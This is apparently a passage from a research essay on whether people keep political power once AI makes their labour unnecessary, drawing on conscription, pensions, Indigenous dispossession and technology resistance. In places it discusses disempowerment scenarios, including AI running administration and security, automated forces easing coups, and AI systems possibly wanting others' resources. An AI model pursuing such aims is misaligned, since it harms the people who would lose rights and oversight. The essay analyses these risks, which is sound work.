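### Conscription and taxes on the rich

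The link between military service and better treatment is clearest in the history of taxation. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries began to tax the rich heavily when they drafted large armies. In Stanford News Service's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve said that top income tax rates never exceeded 10% before 1914. Among countries that mobilised for the First World War, the top rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63%, according to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*. In the Second World War, some countries raised it above 90%.

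Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to the argument that if the state conscripts poor men's labour, it is only fair that the rich give up some of their wealth. Democracies with large armies raised these taxes more than other states did. Wars are expensive however a state fights them, but the countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most.

In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage tested this explanation against the idea that voters were responsible. They used inheritance tax rates from 1816 to 2000 to compare changes in countries that had extended the vote, or had mobilised for war, with changes in other countries over the same years. They found little sign that extending the vote mattered and strong evidence that mobilisation did. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that the study covered 19 countries and that only wars with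 mass mobilisation went with higher taxes on large fortunes.

Other researchers have found limits to this effect. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* covers 20 developed economies and finds much smaller tax increases where war destroyed a lot of buildings and machinery, because governments there wanted the rich to invest in rebuilding.

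This finding would not carry over to a world with human-level AI. The argument for taxing the rich was that they owed something for other people's sacrifice, and machines that fight make no sacrifice. The move away from mass armies began long before AI. Railways had made it possible to move and supply mass armies, but precision weapons such as cruise missiles later made them less useful. Scheve expects drones and professional soldiers to fight future wars and does not expect the old tax rates to return.

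The same research is also a problem for Acemoglu and Robinson, who treat the vote as a promise of redistribution and point out that British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. But that period includes the First World War. If mobilisation caused most of the increase in taxes on the rich, the vote was a weaker promise than their model assumes.

### Elites that wanted reform

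Some elites may have shared power without fearing revolt. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue that many British voters wanted a larger electorate because the existing one encouraged politicians to buy support with jobs and favours.

Suppose a government has 100 to spend and there are 100 voters, of whom only 40 might switch parties. Politicians offer those 40 favours worth 2.5 each, and the other 60 get nothing. The government could instead build sewers worth 1.5 to each voter. The 60 would prefer sewers, but no politician can win by offering them, since the 40 would lose out. Now suppose the electorate grows to 1,000, of whom 400 might switch. The same money buys favours worth only 0.25 each, so sewers at 1.5 become the better offer. The 60 original voters who got nothing, a majority, therefore gain from letting other people vote.

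British cities badly needed such spending. In the 1830s, life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years, and cholera killed about 32,000 people in England in 1831 and 1832. The rich could not fully protect themselves from diseases that spread from poor districts. As the vote expanded, local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. Payments to the poor fell for most of the century, which is hard to explain if the vote was mainly a concession to them.

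Lizzeri and Persico argue that reform could have happened without threats of revolt, though they do not deny that people made them. Their mechanism also doesn't need anyone's labour to be valuable, so it could still operate with human-level AI if the rich and everyone else faced a common danger, such as an epidemic or polluted air. It would be weaker if the rich could protect themselves separately. One part of their account does depend on labour. They suggest that industrialists may have supported reform to get a better-educated workforce, which employers with human-level AI would not need.

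Women's suffrage is another case in which the threat of revolution explains little. British suffrage campaigners bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they could not have overthrown the government. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that women won the vote, in 1918 and 1928, mostly because social values had changed. They add that values could have more influence because this reform did not move much money from rich to poor. Other historians give some credit to women's work during the First World War, which would make labour part of the explanation again. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, moral change can extend rights to people with little power to compel it, at least when those in charge have little to lose.

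### Whether rights outlast their causes

A right can survive after the reason for granting it has gone. The United States ended the draft in 1973 and several European countries later did the same, but none of them took the vote away from people they no longer needed as soldiers. This is evidence against a simple version of the dependence premise. However, these states still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, so they had lost only one of the three reasons to keep them satisfied.

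Britain's hereditary lords also kept formal power long after industry had overtaken land as the main source of wealth, and the House of Lords could block almost any law until 1911. Duvenaud uses the aristocracy as a warning, because it had land and political connections when the Industrial Revolution began but still missed out on most of the new wealth. The lords lost their influence slowly and mostly remained comfortable, but ordinary people without property might fare worse.

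Having rights can also help people keep them. Aidt and Leon-Ablan, in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, found that petitioning increased in areas that gained representation in 1832, partly because people there formed more organisations, and decreased in areas that lost it. Rights are harder to take away from people who have organisations and are used to being heard, whatever the value of their work.

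Democracies can also collapse while their people are still needed. Argentina introduced universal male suffrage in 1912, then had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. In their 1999 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson explain such cases by adding coups to their model. An elite overthrows democracy when a coup costs it less than the taxes it would avoid, so democracy is least stable in very unequal countries. Automated forces might lower that cost, since a plotter would no longer have to persuade thousands of soldiers. The vote would then be a less credible promise, because the elite could more easily take it back.

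How much inequality matters in practice is uncertain. According to a press release on Newswise, Scheve and Stasavage found no support in economic history for the common view that unequal wealth causes democracies to collapse. National income is a better-known predictor of whether a democracy survives. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy fell between 1950 and 1990 in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975.

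All those rich democracies needed their people's work, so the pattern might fail with human-level AI. Whether it would depends on why it held. If democracy survived because well-off people have too much to lose from fighting over power, it could survive wherever people stayed well off, even if their income no longer came from wages. If it survived because rich economies depend on the cooperation of skilled workers, AI that replaced those workers would put it at risk. Neither prosperity nor the need for workers guarantees democracy. In 2020 the research project Varieties of Democracy stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy, after an elected government had weakened the courts and the press, even though the economy had needed workers throughout.

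Several causes probably combined to spread the vote, and human-level AI would not remove them all. States would stop competing for capable workers and soldiers, and conscripts would no longer have a claim on the rich. Moral values, habits of organising and quarrels within the elite could continue, since none of them requires people's labour. But most of these causes helped spread the vote when the elite had little to lose from reform. If nearly all income came from machines, their owners would have much more to lose from letting other people vote.

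The threat of revolt could make owners accept even costly reforms, but only while people could defeat the forces that protect the government or win them over. People would therefore be in a much better position to secure lasting rights if AI replaced soldiers and police after most other workers rather than before them.

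## Retired people, who hold political power without working

Most people over 65 in rich democracies do no paid work, and no army would draft them. Governments still pay them large sums and are wary of cutting the payments. Retired people are therefore the strongest everyday counterexample to the dependence premise, since they keep their influence after employers and armies stop needing them.

Public pensions cost the average OECD country 8.8% of national output in 2023–24, according to OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure*. The figure was 5.2% in the United States and 15.5% in Italy. Spending on old age, a slightly wider measure used in OECD's *Old age pensions*, makes up about 21% of all government spending. The number of recipients is also growing. OECD countries had 22 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2000 and 33 in 2025, and will have 52 by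 2050 (OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025)).

Older people also vote more. USAFacts' *How does voter turnout in the US differ by state* reports that 74.7% of citizens aged 65 and over voted in the 2024 presidential election, compared with 47.7% of those aged 18 to 24. Britain had a similar gap in 2019, at 74% to 47%. But Economics Observatory's *What do we know about voter turnout in parliamentary elections* shows that the two groups voted at almost the same rate in 1964, about 76%, so the British gap opened mostly because turnout fell among the young.

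### How a pension made older Americans politically active

Older Americans were once the least active age group in politics, but by the early 1980s they were more likely than younger adults to vote, donate to campaigns and contact officials. Campbell's *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* attributes this change largely to the public pension. Congress created Social Security in 1935, and at first it paid small sums to a fraction of retired people. By the 1970s it covered nearly all of them and kept most out of poverty.

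Campbell describes three ways the benefit had this effect. It gave people a steady income and let them stop working, so they had time for politics. It gave them an obvious stake in what the government did. It also made them a group. Before Social Security, most old people had to keep working and had little else in common, but afterwards parties and organisations such as AARP, the main American lobby for older people, could appeal to them as pensioners.

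Two trends that rise together are weak evidence that one caused the other. Campbell (2002) devised a better test in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*. Richer Americans normally participate more in politics than poorer ones. If depending on Social Security leads people to participate, this pattern should reverse when Social Security is the issue, because the poorest two-fifths of older people get more than 80% of their income from it and the richest fifth only 18%.

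The pattern did reverse for letters of complaint about the programme, which people were much less likely to write as income rose. People with middling incomes were the most likely to vote and donate with Social Security in mind, and the rich were the least likely. The sample had only 235 older people, few of whom had written a letter of complaint, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A separate survey found that 81% of older people closely followed news about Social Security, compared with 54% of younger adults.

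In 1981 the Reagan administration tried to cut Social Security benefits for people who retired early and to delay cost-of-living increases. Older people flooded Congress with letters, and the administration dropped its proposals within months. Older people later helped to defeat George W. Bush's plan to privatise part of Social Security.

Depending on the state does not always have this effect. Americans on means-tested welfare depend on it just as visibly, but they take part in politics even less than one would expect from their low incomes. Campbell points out that pensioners feel no stigma about defending their benefit because they or their spouses paid into the system. President Franklin Roosevelt said these contributions gave people a "legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions.

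### Why governments struggle to cut benefits

In *The New Politics of the Welfare State*, Pierson (1996) found the same resilience in other countries and programmes. Many scholars had credited trade unions and left-wing parties with building welfare states, which implied that benefits would shrink as those organisations weakened. Pierson tested this in Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden. In Britain, union membership fell from over 55% of workers in 1979 to 35% in 1993, and the Conservatives won four elections in a row. Yet social spending was almost the same share of the economy in 1990 as in 1979.

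Pierson's explanation is that cutting a benefit is politically very different from creating one. Suppose a government takes $1,000 a year from each of 20 million pensioners and divides the savings among 100 million taxpayers, who gain $200 each. The pensioners are more likely to notice the change, and they already have organisations to tell them whom to blame. Voters also tend to punish a loss more than they reward a gain of the same size.

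Another obstacle is that most countries fund today's pensions with money from today's workers. A switch to private saving would force one generation to pay twice, once for its parents and once for itself.

Governments do succeed in cutting pensions when they can hide the loss. Margaret Thatcher's government failed to abolish Britain's earnings-related state pension but reduced it through technical changes that few people noticed. It also made the basic pension rise more slowly. OECD governments have since legislated slower increases and higher pension ages for people who have yet to retire. As a result, they expect pension spending to reach only 10% of national output by 2050. If the number of older people per working-age adult grows as projected, spending per older person will fall by more than a quarter relative to output per working-age adult. Today's pensioners have protected their own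 pensions much better than those of future pensioners.

Pierson's evidence contradicts the idea that a benefit lasts only as long as the bargaining power that won it. But British unions lost members while the economy still needed workers, so his evidence does not show what would happen if that need also disappeared.

### Whether older voters have too much power

Some political scientists worry that people who no longer work have too much influence. Vlandas, in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia*, argues that ageing electorates push governments towards pensions and low inflation, at the expense of education, family policy and growth. Retired people have no jobs to lose in a recession, and their public pensions stay largely intact, so they have less reason to punish a government that manages the economy badly.

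Surveys support part of this. Older people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain were more likely to oppose moving money from pensions to unemployment insurance and help for young job seekers. Across 12 OECD countries, older people were generally less willing to support education spending, and in most of these countries support differed more between age groups than between rich and poor.

In *Interrogating the Political Economy of Age*, Alexander-Shaw finds the British evidence mixed. Four in ten British pensioners want more spending on education, while only three in ten want more on pensions. Sixty per cent of people over 65 name the economy as an important problem. Low inflation also suited many businesses, so pensioners' votes need not explain why governments pursued it. But Alexander-Shaw accepts that older voters can defend a specific interest. Theresa May's 2017 proposal to make people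 pay for social care out of the value of their homes contributed to the Conservatives losing their majority.

These doubts are mainly about whether older people vote selfishly and as a bloc. A simple version of the dependence premise would predict that politicians can ignore older people, and the doubts do not support that prediction.

### Which supports human-level AI would remove

A defender of the dependence premise can reply that pensioners are a special case because a society that still depends on human work supports them. Pensioners differ from people whom AI has replaced in at least four ways.

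Pensioners once worked, and their contributions make the pension feel earned. The first generation displaced by human-level AI could make the same claim, because they would also have contributed. Their children might never have a job, and would then need another basis for feeling entitled, such as residence, which Alaska uses for its oil dividend. Contributions seem to matter mostly because of what people believe about them. Experts describe Social Security as a transfer from today's workers, but the public sees it as insurance that pensioners have already bought. A payment that people regarded as charity would probably be harder to defend.

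Workers also expect to become pensioners, so they have a selfish reason to protect pensions. Without workers, that reason would disappear, but it would also be much less necessary, because most voters would already be receiving the payment. The exception would be the owners of AI companies, who would pay for a benefit that few of them expected to need.

Family ties would survive, since they don't depend on wages. Many workers would rather pay taxes for pensions than support their parents directly, and grandparents care about their grandchildren's schools. But these ties protect pensioners because nearly every taxpayer has older relatives. If a few companies paid most of the tax, their owners would be related to very few of the people who lived on it.

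The last difference is that workers pay for pensions, and human-level AI would remove this source of funding most completely. If a pension is worth half the average wage and everyone of working age has a job, 33 pensioners per 100 workers require a 16.5% tax on wages, and 52 require 26%. With no workers, there are no wages to tax, so the money has to come from AI companies or their owners.

This would also reverse Pierson's argument about concentrated losses. Suppose a government pays 200 million people $10,000 a year each and raises the $2 trillion from 1,000 companies. A 10% cut would cost each person $1,000 and save each company an average of $200 million a year. The companies would have far more reason to lobby for the cut than ordinary taxpayers have today. The recipients would still have far more votes, so their protection would depend even more on elections than pensioners' protection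 does now.

Human-level AI would therefore remove the tax base and, over time, the record of past work and the workers who expect a pension. It would not directly remove free time, a large stake in government policy or a shared identity as recipients, which Campbell found important. People would have all three without anyone needing their labour, so this part of the mechanism would still apply, provided that someone else pays and elections still count.

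### People who do not work and cannot vote

Children neither work nor vote, and Demeny (2011), in *Demographic pressures for change in political-institutional arrangements governing intergenerational transfers*, argues that ageing democracies favour pensioners over the young because only pensioners can vote. Demeny first proposed letting parents vote on their children's behalf in 1986, perhaps with mothers voting for daughters and fathers for sons. Members of the German parliament debated the idea in 2004, but Demeny saw almost no chance that a country would adopt it.

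Comparing state spending on children and pensioners is a useful test of the dependence premise, which holds that governments look after people in proportion to their usefulness. A state that cared only about future work and taxes would spend freely on children and little on pensioners. Vlandas reports that ageing countries instead spend more on pensions over time and less on education and families. Some of that shift is automatic, since a country with more old people and fewer children needs more pensions and fewer schools, but it is still hard to reconcile with the premise.

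Children, however, are far from neglected. Rich countries give them years of free schooling, although they have no votes and could not organise a strike. They do so because parents vote and care about their children, and because states want educated workers. Human-level AI would remove only the second reason. But adults replaced by AI would have no parents in charge of the government, so they could not count on being treated as children are.

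Having a vote is not enough either. Unemployed people can vote, but many are out of work only briefly and have less reason to organise around unemployment. Pierson notes that unemployment benefits were more vulnerable than other programmes to the decline of unions, because often no other organised group defended them. The Reagan administration cut both unemployment benefits and welfare for poor families, but failed to make the pension cuts it wanted in 1981. IPPR's *Half of us* (2024) links differences in who votes to Britain's protection of pensions but not working-age benefits.

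Being comfortable also does not mean having power. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people who live without ordinary jobs and finds that retired people generally report high wellbeing if they chose to stop working. People who depend financially on a spouse can also be content, but they may find it harder to leave an unhappy relationship and are vulnerable if the support ends. Pensioners are in a stronger position because they can help replace the government that pays them.

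### Votes in place of economic leverage

Retired people show that a group can keep political power after it stops being economically useful, as long as elections decide who governs. A politician who needs pensioners' votes has a reason to listen to them even if no employer needs their work. The dependence premise is therefore wrong if it means that every group must be economically useful to keep its influence. It could still be right about a whole population, since pensioners have always lived alongside workers the state depended on.

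Those workers may be part of the reason that governments accept election results. A government that lost an election and refused to leave would need officials to carry out its orders, police to control the protests and taxpayers to keep paying. Most of these people are of working age. Pensioners benefit from workers' ability to refuse, much as they benefit from workers' taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how this protection could weaken if AI took over administration, security and justice. People would formally remain sovereign, but AI systems would carry out much of the law. Protests would matter less to a state that needed little human cooperation and could predict resistance before it began. Retired people's experience cannot show whether elections would still bind such a government, because they have never voted under one.

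It does offer some guidance about timing. Irwin and colleagues want governments to start taxing AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Campbell's and Pierson's findings suggest another reason to act early. A universal payment that rose automatically with prices, if introduced early, would give people a shared interest and time to organise around it while the state still needed many of them as workers, officials and soldiers.

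## Indigenous peoples whose land was wanted and whose labour was not

Retired people can vote, and they live among workers on whom the state depends. Many indigenous peoples in settler colonies had neither protection. Settlers wanted their land but had little use for their labour, and brought in other people to work it. Social scientists have studied these cases for decades and have a theory about what happens when a powerful group does not need a weaker one.

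In *Foundations of a Neo-Marxist Class Analysis*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2004) distinguishes exploitation from another kind of economic oppression. In both, one group is better off because another is worse off, and it keeps its advantage by shutting the other group out of land or other productive resources. An exploiting group also lives partly off the other group's work, so it needs those people to stay alive and keep working. In the other kind of oppression, the oppressor has no use for their work and would gain if they disappeared.

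Wright compares white settlers in South Africa and North America. Both took land from its inhabitants, but white South Africans relied on Africans as tenant farmers, farm labourers and later mineworkers. North American settlers did not rely on Native Americans, so when Native Americans resisted, genocide was an option. Wright recalls the 19th-century American saying that the only good Indian was a dead one, and points out that nobody says this about workers.

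Exploited people also have some power, because they control how hard they work. Their employers must pay for supervision or win the workers' consent. Black South Africans could not vote in national elections on equal terms until 1994, but by the 1980s their unions could shut down mines. Another sociologist, Aage Sørensen, objected that settlers and Native Americans had opposed interests whether or not one group worked for the other. Wright replied that such a conflict develops differently when one side depends on the other.

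A rough formula captures the difference. Settlers gain by removing a people if

L > W + C,

where L is what the people's land is worth to the settlers, W is what their work is worth, and C is the cost of removing them, including any political opposition. Suppose L is 100 and C is 30. If W is 80, removal would cost the settlers more than it gained them. If they find other workers and W falls to 10, removal pays.

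### Why settlers replaced native workers

In *The Settler Complex*, the historian Patrick Wolfe (2013) notes that newly arrived colonists generally tried to get native people to work for them but soon gave up. Native workers could escape to friends and relatives nearby, and many died of diseases the settlers had brought. Settlers also did not want to rely on people they were trying to displace. They turned to slaves, convicts and indentured workers instead.

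Settlers often called native people lazy, a judgement that Wolfe shows depended on where those people were. In Fiji, colonists considered Fijians unfit for plantation work and brought in South Asians. In Queensland, sugar planters imported Fijians to avoid relying on Aboriginal people. The founder of New Orleans proposed trading local Native Americans for enslaved Africans from the Caribbean, because neither group could easily run away in a place it didn't know.

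These examples suggest that being able to withhold work does not always make people safer. In colonial Peru, villagers could flee from taxes and forced labour, which limited how much the Spanish could demand. Settlers who could import workers instead replaced the people who fled. Like the Gulf's migrant workers, Indigenous people had little bargaining power once employers could easily replace them.

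The American South in the 1830s allows a closer comparison, because the same society dealt with two subject peoples at once. The United States forced some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws off their land, and slaveholders moved hundreds of thousands of enslaved Black people into the region to grow cotton. The enslaved population kept growing after Congress banned slave imports in 1808. Wolfe argues that the two groups fared differently because Black people's labour was valuable to their owners. Being needed helped Black people survive as a population, but it was also why they were enslaved. The dependence premise is therefore much weaker as a claim about freedom than about survival.

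### Silver in the Andes, land in the United States

Spain conquered the Inca empire in the 1530s and needed native workers for its silver mines. From 1573 to 1811, it ran a labour draft called the mita (Huaroto and Gallego, 2023, *The Legacy of the Spanish Conquista in the Andes*). More than 200 communities had to send a seventh of their men to the mines at Potosí and Huancavelica.

Native populations appear to have fallen about as much in the Andes, where colonists needed native labour, as in the United States, where they mainly wanted land, which is evidence against the idea that being needed kept people alive. The historian Noble David Cook estimated that what is now Peru had about 9 million people in 1520 and 600,000 in 1620, a fall of 93%. Russell Thornton estimated that more than 5 million native people lived in the area of the 48 adjoining US states before Europeans arrived. The 1900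 census counted about 237,000, a fall of roughly 95%. The starting figures are very uncertain, with estimates for all of North America north of Mexico ranging from 900,000 to 18 million, so the difference between 93% and 95% is not meaningful.

Disease caused much of the loss in both places, but forced labour added to it. Carpio and Guerrero (2021), in *Did the Colonial mita Cause a Population Collapse?*, studied modern surnames and concluded that the mita decimated Peru's native population. Scarritt (2024), in *Extractive Labor*, takes this as a challenge to scholars who treat elimination and exploitation as opposites. Scarritt argues that colonial elites in both Peru and the future United States used race to mark workers as disposable, and profited by using up their lives.

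Mine owners' incentives may also help explain the deaths. Spain needed the Andean population as a whole, but mine owners did not need any particular worker, because they did not own the drafted men and received new ones at regular intervals. If working a man to death earned the owner an extra 20 pesos and cost the colony 100 pesos in lost future work, the owner still profited.

Dependence on native labour mattered more afterwards. The Andean population eventually recovered, and native people still made up more than half of Peru's inhabitants in the 1790s. In the United States they were 0.3% of the population in 1900, partly because so many more settlers had arrived. The Spanish crown also recognised communal landholdings because the communities living on them paid tribute and supplied workers.

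Bolivia shows what could happen when a government stopped needing that tribute. In the first decades after independence in 1825, Bolivia raised more than a third of its revenue from tribute and largely left communal land alone. Tribute became less important as silver exports revived, and in 1874 the government passed a law to break up communal landholding. Native communities held about half the land in 1880 and less than a third by 1930. This is some of the best historical evidence for the dependence premise, although mining and railways were also making the land more valuable. In the formula, L rose while W fell, and either change would have encouraged landowners to take the land.

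### California before and after the gold rush

In California, settlers' need for native labour fell within a few years. Spanish missions and Mexican ranches had relied on it, and native people probably made up more than half the miners in 1848, the first year of the gold rush. The non-native population then grew from about 14,000 to more than 350,000 by 1860, and newcomers drove native miners from the goldfields. In 1851 Governor Peter Burnett told the legislature to expect a "war of extermination" that would last until the Indians were extinct.

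The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that California's native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 by the early 1870s, and that non-natives killed at least 9,400 native people and perhaps more than 16,000. Disease, hunger and the loss of land account for much of the rest of the decline.

Even so, some settlers wanted native workers. An 1850 state law let them take custody of native children and hire people arrested for vagrancy. Historians estimate that this system forced as many as 20,000 people to work. Kidnappers also killed parents to sell their children. Demand for labour was therefore one cause of the killing, which is hard to reconcile with Wright's distinction.

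Native labour was important elsewhere in North America too. Between 1670 and 1715, traders in the Carolinas sold an estimated 24,000 to 51,000 native people into slavery. The fur trade depended on native trappers, and Rose's *Marxism and mode of production in the anthropology of native North America* (2015) describes how the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock linked the trade to the transformation of Montagnais-Naskapi society in Labrador. Monthly Review's *Marx and the Indigenous* cites colonial bounties that paid £50 for a woman or child, dead or captive, and concludes that the aim was genocide, not slavery. These bounties are weak evidence for that conclusion, given how many captives colonists enslaved.

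For a long time, European empires and the early United States also needed native nations as military allies. That need declined sharply after the War of 1812, when Britain stopped backing native resistance to American expansion. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act 15 years after the war ended.

### What courts and governments did with native property

Native nations had land that others wanted, and governments had recognised their claims in treaties. Their history is therefore relevant to the hope that people could live safely on what they own after their work loses its value.

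In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court considered land that speculators had bought directly from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations in the 1770s. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled the purchases invalid, writing that conquest gives a title "which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny". Under the ruling, Native people had a right to occupy their land but could sell it only to the government, which often paid them a few cents an acre. At the time, the government sold public land for at least $1.25 an acre.

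The Cherokees had adopted many institutions their neighbours respected. By 1828 they had a written constitution and a newspaper, and the richest owned plantations and slaves. Georgia nevertheless extended its laws over their territory. The Indian Removal Act of 1830, which authorised the president to negotiate their departure, passed the House of Representatives by 102 votes to 97.

Georgia imprisoned a missionary for living among the Cherokees without a state licence, and he took the case to the Supreme Court. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Chief Justice Marshall ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. President Andrew Jackson wrote that the decision had "fell still born". Georgia kept the missionary in prison until 1833 and gave Cherokee land to its own citizens by lottery.

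In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without authority from their government, signed a treaty giving up the land. John Ross, the principal chief, presented a protest with more than 15,000 names, but the Senate approved the treaty by a single vote. Soldiers began rounding up Cherokees in 1838. About 16,000 were removed, and the usual estimate is that 4,000 died, though others range from 2,000 to 8,000.

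Some reformers later argued that private ownership would protect native people better than treaties had. The Dawes Act of 1887 let the government divide reservations into individual plots. Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres to about 48 million by 1934. The government declared some 60 million acres surplus and opened most of them to settlers. Individual owners lost about 27 million more through sales, unpaid taxes and fraud. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1903 that Congress could also override treaties without native consent.

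The Osage of Oklahoma came closest to living on capital. They kept the oil beneath their reservation under a 1906 law, and they still own it. The law divided the income into 2,229 equal shares, which in 1923 paid more than $30 million, or over $13,000 a share, when few American workers earned $2,000 a year. But the government placed many Osage under white financial guardians, some of whom robbed them. Criminals also murdered at least two dozen people, in several cases to inherit their shares. Federal investigators eventually secured some convictions, and in 1925 Congress restricted who could inherit the shares.

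Other claims have outlasted the governments that ignored them. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken from the Sioux in 1877. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. In 2020 the Court held that the Creek reservation in Oklahoma still existed for the purposes of criminal law. Legal claims can still have value after a century, but these did not protect the people who lost their homes in the meantime.

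### Whether people could live on capital

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that without strong redistribution, almost everything in a fully automated economy would eventually belong to the people who were richest when automation arrived, or to their heirs, and especially to those who saved the most. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Secure property rights would not help them unless someone gave them property first.

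People with modest savings might do better. Trammell expects returns on investment in such an economy to be many times higher than 5% a year. Shares worth $50,000 bring in $2,500 a year at 5%, but would bring in $15,000 at 30%. It would then matter less that someone else owned a million times as much.

Kulveit objects to models that take such ownership for granted. A property right is often an entry in a database, and it has value only if the state can and will enforce it. Anyone who assumes property will be secure is therefore also assuming something about who will hold power.

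Native American history supports Kulveit on this point. The Cherokees had a treaty and won in the Supreme Court, but the officials who could have enforced the ruling wanted them gone. The same legal system protected settlers' property quite well. Ownership was reliable for people the government had reasons to protect, as the dependence premise would predict.

The comparison also suggests how ordinary people could make their property safer. *Johnson v. M'Intosh* put native land in a separate legal category, so courts and Congress could weaken native title without endangering anyone else's. A small shareholder in an AI company holds the same kind of asset as a billionaire, so a government that cancelled small holdings would alarm large investors too. Special accounts for displaced workers, with their own rules and trustees, would be easier to raid, as happened to the Osage.

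Besides ownership, Trammell considers people's power to cause destruction. He argues that democracy could survive after labour loses its value, because people who can cause enough destruction have power even when they are no longer needed for production. He suggests deliberately spreading enough of this power to give everyone a say, much as people took up exercise when their jobs stopped keeping them fit. The Seminoles are a partial precedent. They fought removal from Florida in a war that lasted from 1835 to 1842 and cost the United States tens of millions of dollars. Most were eventually removed, but several hundred stayed. Their resistance raised C in the formula. Automated forces would lower it again, and a government might not tolerate citizens who were able to threaten it.

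### How far the comparison reaches

None of the steps in Wright's mechanism requires the victims' labour to be valuable, so it would still apply in a world with human-level AI. Settlers did need human labour to take and use the land, but they supplied it themselves or took it from people they controlled, and AI could replace that labour too. It is less clear whether the powerful would want what everyone else has.

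Settlers wanted the land that native people lived on. Trammell doubts that the owners of an automated economy would want ordinary houses, and notes that the price of a typical American home buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Natural resources currently earn only about 5% of global income. If that remains true, L would be small and the owners would gain little by dispossessing anyone. But Trammell also expects the resource share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, and people would then occupy land and use energy that the owners wanted. People who lived on public payments would cost the owners money much sooner.

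Political membership is another large difference. Most Native Americans could not vote in the 1830s, and settlers considered them foreigners. People displaced by AI would start out as citizens and make up most of the electorate, which would give them the kind of protection pensioners have. But having some votes is not always enough. Māori men in New Zealand gained four seats in parliament in 1867, but Māori continued to lose land because settlers held nearly all the other seats.

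Deaths from disease make the historical record a grimmer guide to AI than it should be. Epidemics killed people whether or not the colonists wanted their labour, and AI has no obvious equivalent. The removals and the killings in California are better evidence because people chose to carry them out.

Those choices also distinguish the precedent from gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone intending it. Jackson wanted the Cherokees gone, and so did the Georgians who entered the land lottery. The precedent therefore fits best if a small group of people controls AI and wants what others have, or if AI systems have such aims themselves, and less well if institutions drift without anyone intending the result. The distinction is not sharp, since many settlers wanted only a farm, and governments often sent troops after settlers had already moved in.

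Moral limits may also be stronger today. Wright's 1995 essay *The Class Analysis of Poverty* applied the same distinction to unemployed people in American inner cities, whose labour employers did not need. He argued that genocide was no longer politically possible, and that the rich instead contained these people with prisons and segregated neighbourhoods. Containment is less extreme than the fate of native Californians, but Wright was still describing people who had votes and whose interests counted for little.

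These cases narrow the claim that every society so far has depended on its people. Some groups have lived under governments that needed almost nothing from them, and many of those groups fared terribly. But no ruling group has yet been able to do without everyone else. American leaders in 1830 still depended on their own voters, taxpayers and soldiers, and such voters had elected the 97 representatives who opposed the Indian Removal Act.

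## Machine breaking and other organised resistance to technology

Native nations fought removal with petitions, lawsuits and war, and most of them lost. Workers threatened by new machines have resisted in many of the same ways, with more varied results. Their record matters because the best-known accounts of gradual disempowerment describe people losing influence with little resistance.

Jedlička considers this the main flaw in *Gradual Disempowerment* and in a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses build up until society collapses. Both scenarios rely only on feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička argues that a realistic account would also include feedback that holds AI back. For example, layoffs might lead to protests, and protests to regulation that slows the next round of layoffs.

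### How people might hold AI back

Jedlička starts from the idea that people respond to what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. A sound bank can fail if enough customers think it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, if the public blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused, politicians will still face pressure to restrict AI.

People who share a belief may then organise. Jedlička imagines a camp of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or investments depend on AI, opposed by people who have lost work or independence to it. Many of the opponents would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were. Human-level AI would also weaken the loyalists, since AI companies would no longer need most of their own employees. The remaining loyalists would be the owners and people who had grown attached to AI companions.

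Countries would also react differently. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would proceed the same way everywhere.

The most original idea in the paper is the "social singularity". Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a hypothetical point when AI advances so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička suggests that social upheaval could come before that point, because people expect it and act to prevent it, which might stop the prediction from coming true. But a government could also crush the opposition and come out stronger, and Jedlička accepts that nobody can predict which would happen.

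This criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice the danger and work together to stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion. But they say much less about open conflict, and Jedlička is right that periods of rapid technological change have often produced it. Jedlička uses history as a guide to recurring patterns and does not claim that AI will repeat any one case. Jedlička also leaves open when each mechanism would be strong enough to change the outcome, which is a large gap because resistance can be common and still fail.

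### The Luddites

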